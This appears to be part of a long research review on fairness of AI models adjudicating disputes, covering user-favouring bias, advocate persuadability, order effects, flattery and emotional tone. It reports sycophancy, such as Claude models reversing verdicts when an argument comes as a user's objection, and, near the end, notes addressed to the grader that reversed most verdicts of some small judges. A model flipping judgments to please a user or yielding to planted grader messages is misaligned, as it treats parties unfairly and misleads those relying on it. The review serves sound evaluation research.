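GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older model with public weights, scored 0.56. This is good evidence that current leading models no longer favour someone in a moral quarrel merely because that person is the user. It does not show that the models handle one-sided accounts well, because both versions gave only the poster's side.

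An average near 0.5 can also hide changes that cancel out. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Changing only the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, compared with about 8% when the models judged the same text again. The models more often blamed everyone or no one, and less often blamed a single person, rather than simply favouring the narrator. A party could still win or lose because of who told the story, even if users as a group gained nothing.

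Asking for a kinder tone can make models favor the user again. Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive by acknowledging the user's perspective, softening claims and stressing points of agreement. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models gave their judgment first and then rewrote it in a more receptive tone, the scores stayed close to the originals, at 0.48 and 0.50. A company that tells its dispute-handling chatbot to be warm and understanding could therefore unintentionally bias it toward users.

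What the user asks for matters even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict and then an explanation, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When they supplied the dilemma without instructions, that share fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict. Many answers offered support and practical advice instead. The homeowner may therefore get something like a ruling if she asks who is right, but the model is more likely to side with her if she just describes what the contractor did.

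### Leaning against the user

Claude and Mistral's lean toward the friend might look like a healthy correction, and other models have also resisted users who defended themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence to each post in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong. This raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but all three blamed him once he insisted that he had done nothing wrong.

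Users sway a model's moral judgment more when they condemn conduct than when they approve of it. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-5.4 rate morally ambiguous conduct from −5 (unacceptable) to +5 (acceptable), with and without a user's opinion. On stories about fairness and cheating, the largest version's average rating was −3.43 without a user's opinion. When the user rated the conduct −5 and claimed a clear consensus that it was wrong, the average fell to −4.65. When the user rated it +5 and claimed the opposite consensus, the average barely changed, at −3.45. On some other topics, strong approval from the user slightly lowered the rating. There were only five stories per topic, so the details are uncertain, but in a dispute with this pattern, the homeowner would gain more by attacking the contractor than by defending herself.

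Zhou and colleagues do not count movement away from the user as sycophancy, but they point out that it is still a response to what the user said. That makes it a fault in an adjudicator, and a model that penalises the user fails a swap test just as one that favours the user does. The bettor who knew the right answer but lost because he was the one typing had as good a complaint as a friend who lost because the model flattered the user.

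The best argument for leaning against the user is that the user controls the story and the absent party cannot reply. A judge who has heard only from the homeowner should be less confident that she owes nothing. But this caution should depend on what evidence is missing. It should apply equally if a mediator pasted in her statement alone, and it should go away once the contractor has given his side. In the bets, the prompt included both claims, so the model had no missing account to allow for. Even when an account is missing, doubt about the homeowner's claim is no reason to rule for the contractor. The model can say what the answer depends on and ask for his side.

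A homeowner who knew that the model was biased against users could also exploit this by posing as the contractor, so that the model would rule against the contractor. A developer can't make a model fair by balancing this bias with one towards the user. A model that favoured users in half of all disputes and penalised them in the rest could score 50% overall while treating one party unfairly in every case.

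Efforts to reduce sycophancy can over-correct. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming users even where people thought affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did not fix this, because the models tended to apply the instruction to either nearly every prompt or almost none. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a trade-off like the one Shapira and colleagues found with exam questions. Methods that made models less likely to yield to unsupported pressure often made them less likely to accept real evidence too, whether the methods were applied during training or while the model was running. Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence relied on overlapping parts of the network, though the overlap varied between models and tasks.

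In a dispute, this reluctance to accept evidence could hurt mainly the user. Suppose the homeowner is the user and submits the later text withdrawing her approval. An over-corrected model might underweight that text because it came from her, but give it full weight if the contractor had submitted it. Developers could check for this with a swap test in which each party in turn submits the text.

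## How the arguments of two opposing parties move a verdict

If a mediator pastes both statements into the prompt and takes no side, neither the homeowner nor the contractor has the advantage of being the user. One of them will still probably argue better than the other. An adjudicator should listen to both, but the verdict shouldn't depend mainly on who wrote the better statement. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much the verdict depends on who argues better when models decide real legal disputes.

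### Disputes without a known right answer

Suttle and Lillis used appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Several judges usually hear an appeal together, and one who disagrees with the majority can write a dissent. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can read the same facts and law and reach opposite results. Easy cases reveal little about persuasion, because any competent adjudicator should reach the same verdict whoever argues them.

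The method comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They had a model condense each of 500 split decisions from US federal appeals courts into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not recognise the cases. Suttle and Lillis used 15 disputes: five drawn at random from these 500, five recent split decisions from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

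Suttle and Lillis can show that an advocate changed a verdict, but not whether the change made it better or worse. With a trivia question, researchers can check whether an argument moved a model toward the truth or away from it. In a split appeal, the majority's ruling is a poor measure of the right answer, since at least one judge rejected it. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared three 2024 models with the actual rulings, the models agreed with the court in only 46% to 54% of runs, about the rate expected by chance.

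Hard cases also make models contradict themselves. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Claude 3.5 still named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently each time.

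### Four advocates and twenty judges

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates in Suttle and Lillis's study. Each had to write the strongest honest case it could for each side of each dispute, in at most 300 words. They wrote half of the 1,200 submissions from the facts alone and the other half from the facts and a summary of the arguments made in the real case.

The judges were 20 configurations of 2025 models, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to small models with public weights. Most models appeared twice, once with more reasoning before the answer and once with less. In each of the 24,000 trials, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission for each side, each written by a different advocate. It then reasoned step by step and named a winner.

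Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate argued strong and weak positions about equally often. If only the facts and the law mattered to a judge, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that even split:

p2 = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 means one advocate won every time. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's win rate, which is 75% in this example.

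The score also sets a lower limit on the share of verdicts that depend on the advocate. Suppose the homeowner and the contractor exchanged advocates and the judge decided again. The winner would change only if the verdict depended on the advocacy rather than the contract. An advocate who wins 75% of trials from randomly assigned sides must win from both sides in at least half of the disputes. The share of verdicts that would change is therefore at least twice the score.

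Low scores need careful interpretation because the formula doesn't account for which advocate is ahead, so it counts chance gaps between them as persuasion. A judge that decided each of 100 trials by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. All 20 configurations scored higher, and the researchers found the advocates' effect statistically significant in each.

### How much the advocate mattered

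Averaged over all six pairings of advocates, the judges' persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, persuadability ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which means win rates of 63% to 91%. The most persuadable judge in these pairings was a DeepSeek chat model. If the parties had exchanged advocates, at least 81% of its verdicts would have gone to the other party.

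The leading models were steadier, but the choice of advocate still had a large effect on their verdicts. At their larger reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the strongest advocate between 67% and 73% of verdicts against the weakest. By the same arithmetic, swapping the advocates would have changed at least 34% to 47% of those verdicts. These were close cases, chosen because judges had disagreed about them, and advocates should have less effect on a dispute under a clear contract.

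Two other experiments found that the advocate affects the judgment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral and contentious questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. OpenAI's o3 won over 70% of its debates even though each model argued both sides. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese civil trials and scored how closely each judgment matched the real one. Strengthening the plaintiff's side raised the score from 5.47 to 5.82, and strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. That comparison covered only 30 cases, and the same model, Kimi K2.5, both judged them and graded the judgments, so it adds only a little support.

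### Firm judgment or guesswork

A judge may get a low persuadability score because it formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and is guessing. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. A judge who decided cases that way would score very low on persuadability, because the parties' arguments would not affect the result.

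The small model GPT-5 nano, run with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score in the study. To find out what was behind such scores, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano had the highest rate, 58%, which is above the 50% expected by chance. It chose the first party 51% of the time, so its verdicts were close to random and showed no steady preference for either position.

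Some of this switching is ordinary inconsistency between runs. When given no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget returned its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree no more than about 6% of the time. Reversing the order of the arguments changed 18% of its verdicts, so order probably had a real effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests, returned its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in 8% to 15% of cases without any reversal. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which may be only noise.

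The second check used one persuader instead of two. The researchers call this setting bilateral, and the one with two opposed persuaders trilateral. Each judge first decided the case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. In one version, the prompt left out the judge's earlier answer. In the other, the prompt included that answer, and the argument followed as the user's reply.

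The table combines the main trials with both checks. Its first two columns of figures come from trials where the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | Better advocate wins, average of all pairs | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when order is reversed | Verdict changes after one-sided argument, fresh start | Verdict changes after one-sided argument, own answer shown |
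|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The first column alone does not distinguish GPT-5 nano or Mistral Small from the three leading models. But when given only one side's argument, both small models usually gave in to it, while the leading models seldom did when they started afresh. Two opposing arguments seem to have pulled the small models about equally in both directions, which left the verdict to chance or to the order of presentation. Flash-Lite also gave in to one-sided arguments, but it was better at picking out the submissions that other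 judges also found stronger. It therefore looked more persuadable than GPT-5 nano, although it may have understood the arguments better.

The leading models' steadiness seems to reflect a view of the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 disputes, regardless of who was arguing. It preferred the party that had won in court in only six of those 13. A model can therefore consistently favor one party and still disagree with real judges, at least on questions this close.

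Resistance to argument is not always good either. In disputes that had divided appeal judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 7% of cases after reading a competent argument for the other side. The model may already have accounted for the argument and rejected it for good reason, or it may have given the argument too little weight.

### Claude models and their own earlier answers

Suttle and Lillis expected a judge to be less likely to change its verdict if it could see its earlier answer, because people and models often anchor on a position once they have stated it. GPT-5.1 and the larger open-weight models behaved as expected, but the Claude models changed their verdicts much more often when they could see their earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget changed its verdict 11% of the time when it started afresh and 55% of the time when it saw its own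 answer. The figures were 18% and 66% with the smaller budget, and 29% and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning.

The argument was equally good in both versions. What changed was that it now came from a user who disagreed with something the model had said. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy arising from training for helpfulness, and they argue that a trilateral setting largely neutralises it, because there is no single user position for the model to adopt. (Other researchers have studied how models respond when a user disputes a verdict, and their results belong with post-decision challenges.)

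The results support only part of that claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 55% to 11% when the researchers removed its earlier answer, even though it still heard from only one side. In that comparison, no longer presenting the argument as a user's objection to an existing verdict was enough to produce the drop. Suttle and Lillis did not test their view directly, which would require a judge to see its own earlier verdict and then hear from both parties. If the homeowner writes back alone after losing, the dispute becomes bilateral again, and the contractor's earlier statement may not protect him.

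In their trilateral trials, neither party was the user. When one party is the user, giving the model both sides does not remove its bias toward that party. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both parties' accounts of a dispute and varied which party was the user and whose account came first. The models still largely favoured the user. In the bets described earlier, Gemini and GPT-4o also favoured the user, even though the prompt included the friend's claim. Suttle and Lillis's reassurance is therefore reasonable for a mediator who is neither party, but not for a homeowner who types in both her own statement and her opponent's.

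### What an opponent adds

An opposing advocate makes verdicts steadier. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate after hearing either one adviser or two debaters. A single adviser improved the judges' accuracy when it argued for the truth and sharply reduced their accuracy when it argued against the truth. Accuracy varied less with two debaters.

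The 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues had a similar result on questions without a right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time across different debates, compared with 78% when a single persuader argued with it. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its choices. Two advocates' arguments may partly cancel out and leave the judge with its initial view, which makes its verdicts consistent but gives both parties little influence over them.

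Whether the steadier verdict is also more accurate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known technologies, where one side was right. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, so the advocates were evenly matched. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but did not improve when they heard a single persuader. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

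In the deck dispute, as in these debates, each side hears the other's case and can answer it. A skilful argument for the wrong side can lower a judge's accuracy more if the judge starts out mostly right, as the models here did, than if it starts out mostly wrong. An opponent is still worth having, because the duty to hear both sides doesn't depend on whether it raises accuracy. But developers can't assume that adding an opponent will correct a model's mistakes.

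### The advantage of speaking first or last

Adding an opponent doesn't remove position bias either, since one of the two parties has to come first. In Suttle and Lillis's order test, Mistral Small ruled for the second party 65% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 59%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning ruled for the first party 58% of the time. The paper's results table shows a statistically significant lean in seven of the 20 configurations, although the figure in the text is eight. None of the seven was among the leading models.

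These leans understate how much order affects verdicts. Flash-Lite with reasoning ruled for the first and second side almost equally often, yet reversing the order changed 27% of its verdicts. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the total, as they did with leans toward and against the user. A swap test has to compare verdicts case by case to detect this. Running each dispute in both orders is also a possible safeguard.

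The format of the hearing can add to the effect. Carro and colleagues ran their 2025 debates in two formats. In one, both sides wrote each round's argument without seeing the other's. In the other, the second debater could read and answer the first, and won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. Some of that advantage may be position bias, but the second debater also got the last word and an extra chance at rebuttal, which would help even before a judge with no position bias. A homeowner who writes her statement after reading the contractor's has the same advantage, regardless of which statement the mediator pastes first.

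People are sensitive to order too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two accurate accusers who spoke first may have had easier cases to argue.

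### Legal content and rhetorical form

An advocate can win by finding a better point or by making the same point more convincingly. A judge should respond to the first and be wary of the second. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by showing the advocates the arguments professional lawyers had made in the real case, so that weak advocates could use them too. If the judges responded mainly to content, the gap between strong and weak advocates should have narrowed.

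When both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had the lawyers' arguments to work from, average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the change was not statistically significant for any of them. In a more direct test, GPT-4o argued against another copy of itself, and only one copy had seen the lawyers' arguments. GPT-5.1 was tested the same way. The better-informed copy won more often before each of four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so the content of the arguments clearly mattered. But GPT-5.1 kept most of its advantage over GPT-4o when both had the lawyers' arguments, which suggests that selection, structure or style also mattered a good deal.

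The researchers also compared results across countries. Models' legal knowledge is probably strongest for the US and weakest for Ireland. If the substance of arguments persuades judges, differences between advocates should affect a judge more where its legal knowledge is good enough to identify a good argument. Persuadability was higher for the US cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the difference in advocates' success between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40, and with five disputes per country, it may be due to the particular disputes.

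As judges, the Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Overall, submissions did best when their main argument rested on the wording of the law and worst when it rested on the law's purpose. In the deck dispute, the contractor would be arguing from wording if he said that a text message is "written approval". The homeowner would be arguing from purpose if she said that approval clauses exist to prevent surprise bills. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may argue from purpose because the wording is against them, in which case they lose because their position is weak.

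Holding the evidence constant and rewriting one side isolates form more cleanly. Liu and colleagues did this with their human judges, adding jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchor to one side of a debate. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so the alterations did not change form alone. Liu and colleagues had kept only alterations that swayed at least one of six language models, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have a smaller effect. Suttle and Lillis have no equivalent figure for their judges and say they cannot quantify how much content and form each contributed.

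### Whether experts see the same quality

Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of submissions, each pair arguing for the same party, and to pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With so little agreement, their ratings are a weak basis for judging whether the models favored the better submissions.

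Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the models consistently ranked it least persuasive. The models may therefore have been responding to features that the graduates did not value, but the graduates' rankings are weak evidence for this because the two barely agreed with each other. They were also recent law graduates, not experienced judges.

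The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues gives another reason not to equate persuasion with quality. Models won more debates when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand, but when GPT-5 compared individual arguments side by side, it rated the arguments that models had written against their own views as clearer and more relevant.

### When a better advocate's win is undue

Suppose the contractor's first statement leaves out the homeowner's text, "fix whatever's rotten", and a better advocate finds it and argues that it counts as written approval. If the verdict changes, the change is legitimate, because the judge has learned something relevant to the contract. Now suppose that both versions of the statement quote the text and make the same legal point, but one is more fluent. If only the fluent version wins, the difference is undue persuasion, because how well the contractor writes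 doesn't affect what the homeowner owes.

Many cases fall between these. The plain version of an argument may be so muddled that the judge misses the point, and clearer writing then helps it decide on the merits. The judge's reading is as much at fault there as the advocacy. A persuadability score alone, whether high or low, can't show whether a model is fair, because it treats discovering the text message and polishing a sentence as the same thing.

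Human courts tolerate some inequality of this kind. People hire lawyers of different ability, and nobody expects each lawyer to win exactly half the time. Suttle and Lillis have no figures for how strongly the same submissions would sway senior lawyers or judges, so their results can't show that models are more easily swayed than people are. They regard the acceptable level of inequality as a political question that depends partly on how a justice system treats people who are less able to argue for themselves.

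There is a good case for setting that level lower for a model than for a court. Parties who turn to a model will often have no lawyer, and the one who writes better, or has a better model write for them, starts with an advantage unrelated to the facts about the deck. The strongest and weakest advocates in these trials were only as far apart as two OpenAI models of different ages. The judges also had to rule on what they were given. A small claims judge who suspected that the homeowner had left something out could ask whether she ever withdrew her approval, and she might then remember the later text on her phone.

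## Flattery, pity and other appeals to the judge

A party can also try to win over the judge without arguing the case. The homeowner does this when she opens by calling the model fairer than any court, and she would do it again if she pleaded that the bill had ruined her month. If such an appeal changes the verdict, it is plainly undue persuasion.

### One sentence added to a wrong answer

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested appeals to graders of mathematics, where the right mark doesn't depend on what a student tells the grader. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from simple arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. Fourteen models from 2024 and early 2025 then graded the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence. The sentences used seven techniques.

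The main results cover four of the judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on the six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique. The last column shows the average of the published changes over all 24 cases, including those where scores fell.

| Technique | What the added sentence told the grader | Cases where scores rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change, all cases |
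|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You gave similar solutions high marks before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | I took care over this, so please be fair in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model built for logic would agree with this | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked this | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | With your expertise, you will see the reasoning | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
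| Majority | 93% of people agree with this | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | It may have flaws, but I did my best | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The count includes any rise, however small, so a sentence with no effect would coincide with a rise in about 12 of the 24 cases by chance. Flattery coincided with a rise in 16, not far above that. GPT-4o even gave lower marks to flattering solutions on five of the six benchmarks, and it did the same with pity.

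The result for pity is hard to interpret because the sentences also included an admission that the solution might be flawed. A grader could reasonably treat that admission as information about the solution. A cleaner test of sympathy would mention only the student's hardship.

Consistency, the strongest technique, relies on a factual claim. In the deck dispute, the contractor might write that the model has always ruled for the builder when there was a text message. Courts give weight to earlier rulings, so the claim would matter if it were true. But a model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier rulings, and the contractor could have made them up. The authority sentence also contains a factual claim, and other experiments have tested expert endorsement in more detail.

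Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Scores rose in more cases with Llama 3.1 70B than with Llama 3.1 8B, and with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini.

### What a small rise does to a verdict

Without an appeal, the wrong solutions in the 24 cases averaged about 3.5 out of 5. A 1.21% rise from that average is about 0.04 points, and a 3.55% rise is about 0.12 points.

Suppose a model scores the contractor's claim from 0 to 5 and orders the homeowner to pay if the score is above 2.5. If flattery adds 0.04 points, it changes the verdict only when the claim would otherwise have scored between 2.46 and 2.5. If claims were spread evenly over the scale, flattery would change fewer than 1% of verdicts, and a consistency appeal would change about 2.5%. Both shares would be higher if many claims scored close to 2.5, as they might in disputes that the parties could not settle themselves.

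That calculation assumes that every score rises by the same amount. An average rise of 0.04 could also mean that one score in a hundred rose by four points while the rest stayed the same. A four-point rise would often reverse a verdict. The averages do not show which happened.

The starting scores are more worrying than the rises. A judge that passed everything above 2.5 would have passed many of these wrong solutions without any flattery. Some credit was reasonable because the graders also had instructions to consider clarity and completeness, but their failure to penalise errors probably mattered more than the appeals.

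### Combined appeals, direct comparisons and warnings

Hwang and colleagues ran three further tests using only Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge. The first combined two techniques in one solution. Consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, whereas neither alone had raised them by more than 3.4%. Flattery appeared in only one of the ten most effective pairs. Combined with consistency, it raised scores by 3.7% to 7.6%, which was more than the sum of their separate effects on every benchmark. A compliment may therefore help a party more when it accompanies a stronger appeal.

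The second test is closer to a dispute. The judge compared two solutions to the same problem and could declare a tie. Without appeals, solution A won 36% of the comparisons and solution B won 41%. When A included a consistency appeal, A won 42% and B won 40.5%. Nearly all of A's gain came from comparisons that had been ties. If that pattern holds elsewhere, such appeals mainly matter when the judge sees little difference between the two sides. The test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The published table has no row for flattery.

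The third test covered two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion partly reduced the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency, but did not help against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the judge often included the persuasive language in its justification.

### Explanations that lower the threshold

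Judges can also go wrong when nobody flatters them or pleads with them. Suppose the contractor submits a photograph of the joists and says it shows rot. The model can see the photograph, so his explanation should help only if it points to something in the picture. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement with medical images, charts and other pictures.

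Fourteen models received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. The answer came either alone or with a supporting explanation of about 80 to 100 words. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers (96 wrong and 84 right) and the explanations.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with an ordinary explanation and 28.6% when the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning behind the answer. They rejected 29.9% when explanations had been rewritten using 41 persuasion techniques, so deliberate persuasion was no more effective than an ordinary explanation.

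A judge might reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it has become readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a statistical method widely used in psychology, separates the two. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects:

discriminability = z(W) − z(R)

threshold = [z(W) + z(R)] / 2

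The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability is high when a judge rejects many wrong answers and few right ones. A judge with a lower threshold accepts both right and wrong answers more readily.

Without explanations, W averaged 42.4% and R averaged 23.3%, which gives a discriminability of about 0.54 and a threshold of −0.46. With ordinary explanations, W fell to 29.7% and R to 12.6%, so discriminability hardly changed, at 0.61, while the threshold fell substantially, to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and found the same pattern. Across the three kinds of explanation, the average threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, a rise that could be due to chance.

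The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and did not reflect most of the change.

An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it supported the answer they were judging. Vague filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. The effect also varied by model. Judges with public weights rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of them, although explanations also misled Luna on a second set of images. The judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, but explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers when they were asked to reason first.

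A lower threshold matters most when only one party gives an explanation. If the contractor explains why the photograph shows rot and the homeowner says nothing, the model may accept his account too readily. If she also explains why the wood looks sound, the two effects may partly cancel, but the study didn't test this because it presented only one answer at a time.

In the same study, step-by-step explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 percentage points. When a model rewrote those explanations to include a compliment, the reduction was 14.3 points if the model could see the image and 12.8 if it could not. The compliments therefore added almost nothing. Positive emotional appeals were the weakest of the 41 techniques, with reductions of 9.1 and 8.5 points.

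### Angry, sad and cheerful answers

Emotional tone had a much larger effect on newer judges, but it hurt the side that showed distress. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 kept their choice between a better and a worse answer after a rewrite of one answer. Existing rewrites made the better answer angry, fearful or sad, or the worse answer cheerful. Other rewrites added a fake book reference to the worse answer. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

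| Judge | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Better answer sad | Worse answer cheerful | Worse answer with fake book reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 18% | 21% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 9% | 18% | 21% | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 14% | 22% | 31% | 98% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 9% | 29% | 42% | 98% | 69% |

Rewriting answers in an angry tone changed 91% of verdicts by Opus 5.5, one of the strongest judges in the comparison. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare each rewrite with its original to check that rewriting had not damaged the answer. Counting only the rewrites that both models approved changed the figures by a few points at most.

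However, these were answers to users' requests, and the judges had instructions to consider helpfulness after correctness and compliance with the request. A furious reply may be less helpful, so some penalty for tone could be reasonable. That reason doesn't apply to a dispute, where the contractor's anger at being unpaid is irrelevant to whether the text message counts as written approval. If a model penalized his tone anyway, he could lose to a calmer homeowner on identical facts. A swap test that rewrites each party's statement in a neutral tone could detect this.

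The results also give little support to the idea that appeals to pity work on a model. A sad version of the better answer usually lost, and the pleas in the mathematics experiment lowered marks on average. Neither experiment tested a party who calmly describes real hardship, and how human judges respond to sympathetic parties is a separate question.

Fake references changed about 30% of verdicts, far more than cheerfulness did, even though they added no evidence. However, they worked by giving the answer false authority rather than by pleasing the judge.

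### Messages addressed to the grader

Subramanian also added messages to the wrong answers, addressed to the judge and vouching for the answer. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. A message claiming that someone had verified the answer reversed only 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts by the Claude models and GPT-5.6, and no message reversed more than 5% for any of them. The messages often made these models more accurate. With the verification claim, Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it treated the claim as evidence against the answer.

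That rise should be interpreted cautiously because the messages appeared only on wrong answers, so a judge that distrusted every such message would automatically do better on this test. Had the messages appeared on right answers, the same distrust could have lowered accuracy. If the homeowner has the stronger case, she shouldn't lose because she clumsily ends her statement by telling the model how to rule. A false claim that somebody had verified her account would be different, since it might bear on her honesty.

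Other judges were much easier to manipulate. The same note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that ran without reasoning. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. The note changed no more than 4.7% of each model's correct verdicts for five of them, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. Decision models are cheap to run, so a platform handling thousands of complaints might well choose one. It would need to test that particular model, since neither the price nor the type of model predicts how easily it can be manipulated.

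### How strong flattery is

Flattering the judge does little to win a favourable verdict. In the mathematics experiment it raised marks by only about 0.4% on average, much less than appeals to consistency and reciprocity did, and compliments had almost no further effect when added to explanations of images. Vouching for an answer also mostly failed with the newer Claude and GPT models. An ordinary explanation, a fake reference or a change of emotional tone had a much larger effect, although the studies variously measured marks, rejection rates and changed verdicts, so their results are not directly comparable.

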